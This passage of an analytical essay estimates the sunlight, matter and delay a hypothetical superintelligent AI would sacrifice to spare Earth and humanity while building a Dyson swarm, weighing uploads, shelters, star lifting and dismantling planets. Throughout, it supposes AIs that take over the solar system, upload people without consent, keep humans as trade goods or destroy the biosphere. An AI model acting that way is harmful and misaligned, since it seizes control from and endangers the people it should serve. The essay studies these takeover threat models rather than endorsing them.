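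To upload someone, the AI would have to scan the brain finely enough to capture whatever makes that person who they are, turn the scan into a working model, and run it with a simulated body and surroundings. Nobody has done this for a human brain or knows how much detail it would take. Commonly quoted estimates of the computing needed range from about 10¹⁵ operations per second, if groups of neurons can be treated as units, to 10²⁵, if the chemistry inside each cell matters. The table converts these estimates to power, assuming today's best chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations per joule (own calculation).

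| Operations per second | Power with today's chips | Power with chips a million times as efficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 kW | 1 mW |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 MW | 1 W |
| 10²² | 10 GW | 10 kW |
| 10²⁵ | 10 TW | 10 MW |

Uploads therefore may not use less energy than bodies. With today's chips, only the simplest kind of emulation would use less power than a sealed shelter, which needs 11.8 kilowatts. With chips a million times better, an emulation at 10²² operations per second would use about as much power as the shelter, and one at 10²⁵ would use nearly half of a person's share of Earth's sunlight. Greenblatt's ranking assumes that a fairly coarse emulation is enough or that the AI's computers are extremely good. Nothing known rules out either possibility, but I see no stronger reason to think them likely.

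Storing brain scans without running them would take little material. If each scan took 10¹⁷ bits, about a thousand for each of a hundred trillion connections between neurons, eight billion scans would fit in 16 kilograms of the diamond memory that Armstrong and Sandberg describe (own calculation).

### What the cheap options leave out

A commenter under Greenblatt's notes pointed out that an AI could keep its uploads paused until it met someone who valued them. It might never meet anyone who did, and for the uploaded people that would be the same as death. Greenblatt agreed, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run them would do so, because running a few would take so little of its resources.

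He counts an upload as death if the person did not consent and would still object after thinking it over, even if the upload itself is harmless. Another commenter imagined an AI that offers people a choice between dying, living in a poor shelter and being uploaded into luxury, and doubted that choosing the upload would be real consent. Others said that many religious people would find being copied and traded to aliens more frightening than an ordinary death.

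Greenblatt's main reply is that an AI that cares what people want would find it natural to respect their wish to stay physical, since this would take few extra resources. This argument is weaker if the AI instead keeps people as something to trade. One of his critics argued that uploads would then be better to trade, because the AI could offer copies to many kinds of buyer and rebuild the solar system later for any who wanted the original. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider nearly as bad as death.

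Even the physical options save very little besides people. The Stanford torus carries 5,000 tonnes of plants and 900 tonnes of animals, mostly crops and livestock. Forests, reefs and almost every wild species would be gone. Greenblatt says that a very small motive to keep humans alive might not stop an AI from boiling the oceans and destroying the biosphere while people lived in a shelter. A commenter added that if the AI also cared about whales or chimpanzees, protecting everyone it cared about would take far more resources, because wild animals depend on whole ecosystems.

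So an argument that human survival would take few of an AI's resources does not carry over to preserving Earth. If an AI had only the Sun and would devote at most one part in ten billion of its resources to keeping humans alive, the threshold in Greenblatt's 35 percent estimate, spacious habitats for everyone would take a thirtieth of that limit. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take four and a half times the limit (own calculation).

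## How the total changes with the assumptions

How much sunlight, material and time an AI would give up to spare Earth depends on how it builds and what it wants. The table gives three values for each item (own calculation). The low column assumes an AI that builds carefully and wants only power. The central column assumes a plain gap in the reference design, a screen against the swarm's heat, access to the giant planets and a delay of one month. The high column assumes wasteful engineering and an urgent need for rock.

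| Item | Low | Central | High | Measured against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth's sunlight | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | The Sun's output |
| Light that passes through the gap but misses Earth | 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% | The Sun's output |
| Protection from the swarm's heat | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵, plus 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year | The swarm's material |
| Earth's matter | 0 | 1.5% | 51% | Heavy elements in all the planets (central), the rocky planets (high) |
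| Delay | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Reachable galaxies |

The lowest figure for sunlight is based on an AI that spares Earth only until the ageing Sun would have killed its plants anyway. The highest is based on lamps that are 50 percent efficient. Lamps make the gap unnecessary, so the high values in the first two rows never occur together. The yearly figure for heat protection is for propellant. If ion engines had to hold the outer parts of the screen in place, they would use about 6 percent of the screen's mass a year, or an Earth mass every 20 million years (own calculation).

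The first two rows can be added together because both are shares of the Sun's output. In the central case they total 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it light that misses Earth. For an AI that stays in the solar system, the loss from delay can be added too, since a month's delay loses 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's remaining output. The screen's mass can be added to Earth's, but it is less than a millionth as large.

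The AI can't add half of the nearby rock to 0.7 percent of the sunlight until it decides how much power a kilogram of rock is worth. It also can't directly add a percentage of the Sun to a percentage of the reachable galaxies, because the galaxies are a vastly larger total.

### What it would take to replace Earth's rock

One way to compare matter with the other items is by the time it takes to replace. Suppose an AI needs two Earth masses of rock, about what the four rocky planets contain. Earth holds about half of that, so an AI that spares Earth can get the other half from Uranus. This would take about 20 years if the AI had to lift only part of Uranus, and about 45 if it had to take the whole planet apart to reach the rock. Both figures include the 15 years the material would take to fall inwards.

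If the rock is equally useful in every year the AI has it, getting half of it 20 to 45 years late reduces its total usefulness over the Sun's remaining life by 2 to 5 parts in a billion. An AI that discounts the future at 1 percent a year would lose 9 to 18 percent of the rock's value (own calculation). An AI that wants as much matter as possible stays one Earth short permanently.

The largest item therefore depends on the kind of AI. In the table, every AI except the first catches the light that misses Earth.

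| Kind of AI | Largest item | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient, wants only the Sun's power, leaves a plain gap | Light that misses Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Patient, wants only the Sun's power | Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| Patient, needs two Earth masses of rock | Wait for rock from Uranus | 2–5 × 10⁻⁹ of the rock's value |
| Needs the same rock, discounts at 1% a year | Wait for rock from Uranus | 9–18% of the rock's value |
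| Patient, spreads to other galaxies | A month's delay | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies |
| Races an equal rival, both doubling weekly | A month's delay | Its share falls from 50% to under 5% |

Protecting Earth from heat is never the largest part of the total as long as the AI can aim its radiators or build a screen. An AI that couldn't steer its collectors at all would lose about 96 percent of the Sun's output.

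### Earth measured against larger totals

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* compares the sunlight that reaches Earth with the output of one star, while Christiano and Greenblatt count everything an AI could eventually reach. Ord puts the available starlight at roughly 4 × 10³⁷ watts for the Milky Way and 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts for the reachable universe. The table compares Earth with these totals (own calculation). It estimates the Milky Way's mass by multiplying Armstrong and Sandberg's count of 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars by Ord's average of half the Sun's mass per star.

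| Total | Earth's sunlight as a share of its light | Earth's mass as a share of its mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rocky planets | – | 51% |
| All eight planets | – | 0.22% |
| The Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Milky Way's stars | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 6 × 10⁻²⁹ |

The last row is the roughest estimate. Its mass includes dark energy, and if each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies were as bright as the Milky Way, Earth's share of the light would be about 20 times smaller.

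One forum estimate puts the hole in a finished Dyson sphere at 10⁻¹² of the AI's resources, and the usefulness of killing humans to a galaxy-sized AI at about 10⁻³⁵. The first figure is 450 times too small for Earth's sunlight and 14 million times too small for a plain gap in the sphere. It would be about right for keeping everyone in sealed shelters, since 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output is 48 kilowatts per person. The second figure is further off, since 10⁻³⁵ of the Milky Way's light is 400 watts, enough to run four human bodies. Even the same share of the reachable universe would supply only half of the 800 gigawatts that eight billion bodies use (own calculation).

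Earth uses 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts in every row, however large the total. A commenter in the same discussion objected that the absolute amount is what counts, because a galaxy-sized AI could do more with each watt than a smaller one. Another critic, commenting on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, argued that caring in proportion to one's total wealth is a human habit that an advanced AI would probably lack. Greenblatt answered that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

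The choice of total matters only if the AI would give up more for Earth as its resources grow. For example, if it would give up a billionth of whatever it has, that billionth covers more of what Earth needs as the AI expands. Expansion doesn't help Earth if the AI instead weighs Earth against the best other use of the same power.

The loss from delay doesn't shrink in the same way. As a share of the reachable universe's resources, the loss from a month's delay is about 10¹⁸ times the loss from lighting Earth.

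An AI that wants other galaxies might not need to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's launches take six hours with all of the Sun's output. A swarm that caught only 1 percent of the light would need 25 days, and the extra time would put about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies out of reach, slightly less than a month's delay would. Even with no gap and no screen, Earth would lose 2.4 watts per square metre of sunlight and gain up to 3.4 of infrared, so most of the change would cancel out (own calculation). The AI would give up the other 99 percent of the Sun's output, but the Sun is only one of at least 10²⁰ stars.

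### Taking the Sun apart

These figures assume that the AI leaves the Sun shining. A LessWrong post about "eating" the Sun predicts that somebody will instead turn most of it into machines within 10,000 years. The post argues that computers need mass and energy to exist much more than they need energy to run, that the Sun holds nearly all the mass within four light-years, and that letting it burn wastes material that nobody can get back.

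The Sun brightens as it ages, but removing some of its mass, a technique called star lifting, would slow its fusion. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) estimates that removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year would keep Earth's sunlight steady. This would take 0.03 to 3 percent of the Sun's output, depending on the method, and add 6 to 10 billion years to the Sun's normal life. An AI that wanted the Sun to last longer would have reason to do this even if it didn't care about Earth.

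An AI that dismantled the whole Sun would have much more energy, so Earth's share would be smaller. The table shows the share needed to light Earth for five billion years (own calculation). For cases where the Sun no longer shines, the calculation assumes perfectly efficient lamps. The black-hole figure uses Ord's estimate that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light.

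| What the AI does with the Sun | Total energy (J) | Share needed to light Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lets it shine for 5 billion years | 6 × 10⁴³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Fuses all its hydrogen in reactors | 9 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Drops it into a black hole | 1 × 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Turns all its mass into energy | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The lamp itself would burn surprisingly little. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, so replacing Earth's sunlight takes

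1.74 × 10¹⁷ W / 6.3 × 10¹⁴ J/kg ≈ 275 kg/s

A lamp that fused hydrogen and turned all the energy into light would use 8.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of hydrogen over a billion years, just under 1 percent of the mass of Ceres. If only a third of the energy became light, the lamp would need about 830 kilograms a second. The Sun's hydrogen could run a perfectly efficient lamp for 1.6 × 10²⁰ years (own calculation).

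Harry also says his artificial sun would use 300 kilograms of fuel a second, but the mix of helium and hydrogen he proposes releases 1.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram, so it would need about 1,330 kilograms a second. His estimate that the giant planets hold enough of this fuel to light Earth for 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years is consistent with that lower yield. An AI could therefore use all of the Sun's output and still power Earth's artificial sun with fuel from Jupiter.

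The speed of taking the Sun apart is a bigger problem than the fuel. The job needs roughly as much energy as the Sun emits in 20 million years. Doing it in 10,000 years would take 2,000 times the Sun's present power, which the AI would have to get from fusion. If a tenth of that power became heat near the Sun, the AI would have to block 99.9985 percent of the heat heading for Earth to limit the added heating there to 1 watt per square metre. A screen that absorbed 2 percent of the infrared would let through about a hundred times too much.

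Building the reactors would also take rock. A commenter under the post suggested reactors that each weigh a thousand tonnes and produce 100 gigawatts. Enough of these to finish in 10,000 years would weigh 1.3 times as much as Earth (own calculation).

Removing mass from the Sun can also move Earth. Scoggins and Kipping explain that Earth's orbit stays the same if the lifted matter remains inside it and is spread evenly. If the matter leaves the solar system slowly, the radius of the orbit multiplied by the Sun's mass stays constant:

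a × M = constant

Earth would orbit at 2 AU if the Sun lost half its mass, and would drift away if the Sun lost nearly all of it. A lamp near Earth could travel with the planet.

Even gentle lifting can go wrong. Harry simulated a rate two and a half times as high as Scoggins and Kipping's. After 5.1 billion years, the Sun has lost 13 percent of its mass and shines at 88 percent of today's brightness, and Earth orbits at 1.15 AU. Harry counts this as habitable, but Earth would receive only

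0.88 / 1.15² ≈ 67%

of its present sunlight (own calculation). In the climate models, the oceans freeze over after a cut of 6 to 10 percent, so Earth would need extra light or a much thicker greenhouse.

### A brighter Sun and a longer plan

If nobody interferes with the Sun, Earth will eventually need intervention to stay habitable. The Sun will be about 10 percent brighter in a billion years. As Earth warms, rain will dissolve rock faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Plants could then die from lack of carbon dioxide, or from heat if warming speeds up this process only slightly.

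*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) compares these two endings using 29 runs of a three-dimensional climate model. With a strong response, carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million, the usual limit for plants such as maize, in 1.35 billion years. The hardiest plants might last until it reaches 1 part per million, in 1.84 billion years. With a weak response, Earth becomes too hot for most land plants in 1.68 billion years and for all land plants in 1.87 billion years.

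*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) raises the estimated time until land plants die out from about 1 billion years to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion. Other work is less optimistic. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that the biosphere is still likely to last at least a billion years, but that large random swings in outgassing could end it sooner. *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated Atmosphere* (2021) estimates that the air will hold enough oxygen for animals for less than 1.5 billion years.

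An AI that left Earth its natural sunlight for 1.8 billion years and then stopped would give up about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of all the light the Sun has left to emit. To keep Earth habitable for longer, it would have to shade the planet. Scientific American's *What Will We Do When the Sun Gets Too Hot* suggests particles in the stratosphere as a first remedy. An AI with a swarm could let less light through the gap and keep the rest. A billion years from now, the light it kept this way would supply 1.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 900 times as much power as humanity uses today. If it held Earth's light at today's level until the Sun ran out of hydrogen in its core, it would give up 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's remaining light, compared with 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ without shading (own calculation).

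Keeping Earth habitable for billions of years would take some extra power. Harry expects plate tectonics to stop in about 1.45 billion years as Earth's interior cools, which would end the recycling of elements that life needs. Replacing the interior's 47 terawatts of heat would take 0.03 percent of the power Earth receives as sunlight. Even if the AI wasted nine tenths of the energy it used for this, the total power it gives up would rise by only about 0.3 percent.

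Over short periods, Earth's sunlight adds little to the total. Lighting Earth for a thousand years takes as much energy as the Sun emits in 14 seconds. If an AI starts a month late and stays in the solar system, lighting Earth would take 184 million years to use as much energy as the AI lost to the delay. With a plain gap, the lost light equals the loss from the delay after only 6,000 years (own calculation).

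### A patient builder that uses Mercury

Suppose an AI wants the Sun's power for as long as the Sun lasts, has no plans for other stars and doesn't mind waiting. It starts by sending 3,900 tonnes of panels to Mercury, enough to cover the first square kilometre in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. With a perfectly efficient launcher, lifting them off Earth would take as much energy as the world uses in 13 seconds. The launch would therefore release too little heat on Earth to be an obstacle. Keeping Earth habitable may not delay the AI, and a month is a generous estimate of any delay.

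The AI needs the screen in place about 4.7 years before the swarm is complete. By then the swarm is adding an area equal to the screen's in a little over a day. The collectors also start turning edge-on whenever they pass between Earth and the Sun.

The AI then adds collectors just beyond Earth to catch the light that misses the planet. The swarm's factories, at their final pace, could make enough of them in about three hours. Adding a fifth more collector area would also catch the light that escapes while collectors are turning. In roughly a year, each square metre would collect as much energy as it took to make and move it, so an AI that wants power would build these collectors for its own benefit (own calculation).

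The AI gives up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output as sunlight for Earth and loses at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ through delay. The screen and the outer collectors use about 0.02 percent of Mercury's mass, taken from the half of the planet not used for the mirrors. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the request to Arnault is for about $80, or $63 if the AI shades Earth as the Sun brightens (own calculation). Leaving Earth's matter in place adds nothing to the total, because this AI doesn't need more rock.

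### A hurried builder that wants all nearby rock

Suppose the AI's economy doubles every week, it needs two Earth masses of rock for its computers, and it discounts the future at 1 percent a year. After six and a half weeks, its industry reaches the 1 percent heat limit on Earth and moves into space, where it doubles every 12 days if it can process and place each batch of material in a month. A month is optimistic, since Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun. The move delays the AI by about 35 days, which reduces the value of everything it will have by 0.1 percent.

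The swarm needs 38 more doublings and is complete about 16 months after the start. The AI then dismantles Venus and Mars in about five months, using a tenth of its usable power.

Lifting material off Venus would create a danger for Earth that the patient builder never faces. If the work released only as much heat as the power spent on lifting, Earth would receive about 150 watts per square metre, averaged over its surface, when Venus was closest. Together with normal sunlight, that would far exceed the runaway limit. The screen between Earth and the Sun wouldn't help, because Venus is often well to one side of the Sun in Earth's sky. If the AI worked only while Venus was on the far side of the Sun, Earth would receive about 4 watts per square metre, and the screen would block most of that (own calculation). Otherwise the AI would need a second screen or a slower schedule.

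After about 21 months, the AI has one Earth mass of rock and wants another. Taking Earth apart would provide it in 203 days, while taking Uranus apart would take 20 to 45 years. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the wait for Uranus reduces the value of the AI's rock by 9 to 18 percent. On Arnault's scale, that is $15 billion to $31 billion, far more than the cost of either the 35-day delay or the light lost through the gap.

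This result depends heavily on how much the computers weigh. If they weighed no more per watt than today's AI servers, Venus alone could supply the material for them, and the AI wouldn't need Earth's rock. Its largest loss would then be the 0.1 percent from starting late, or $160 million.
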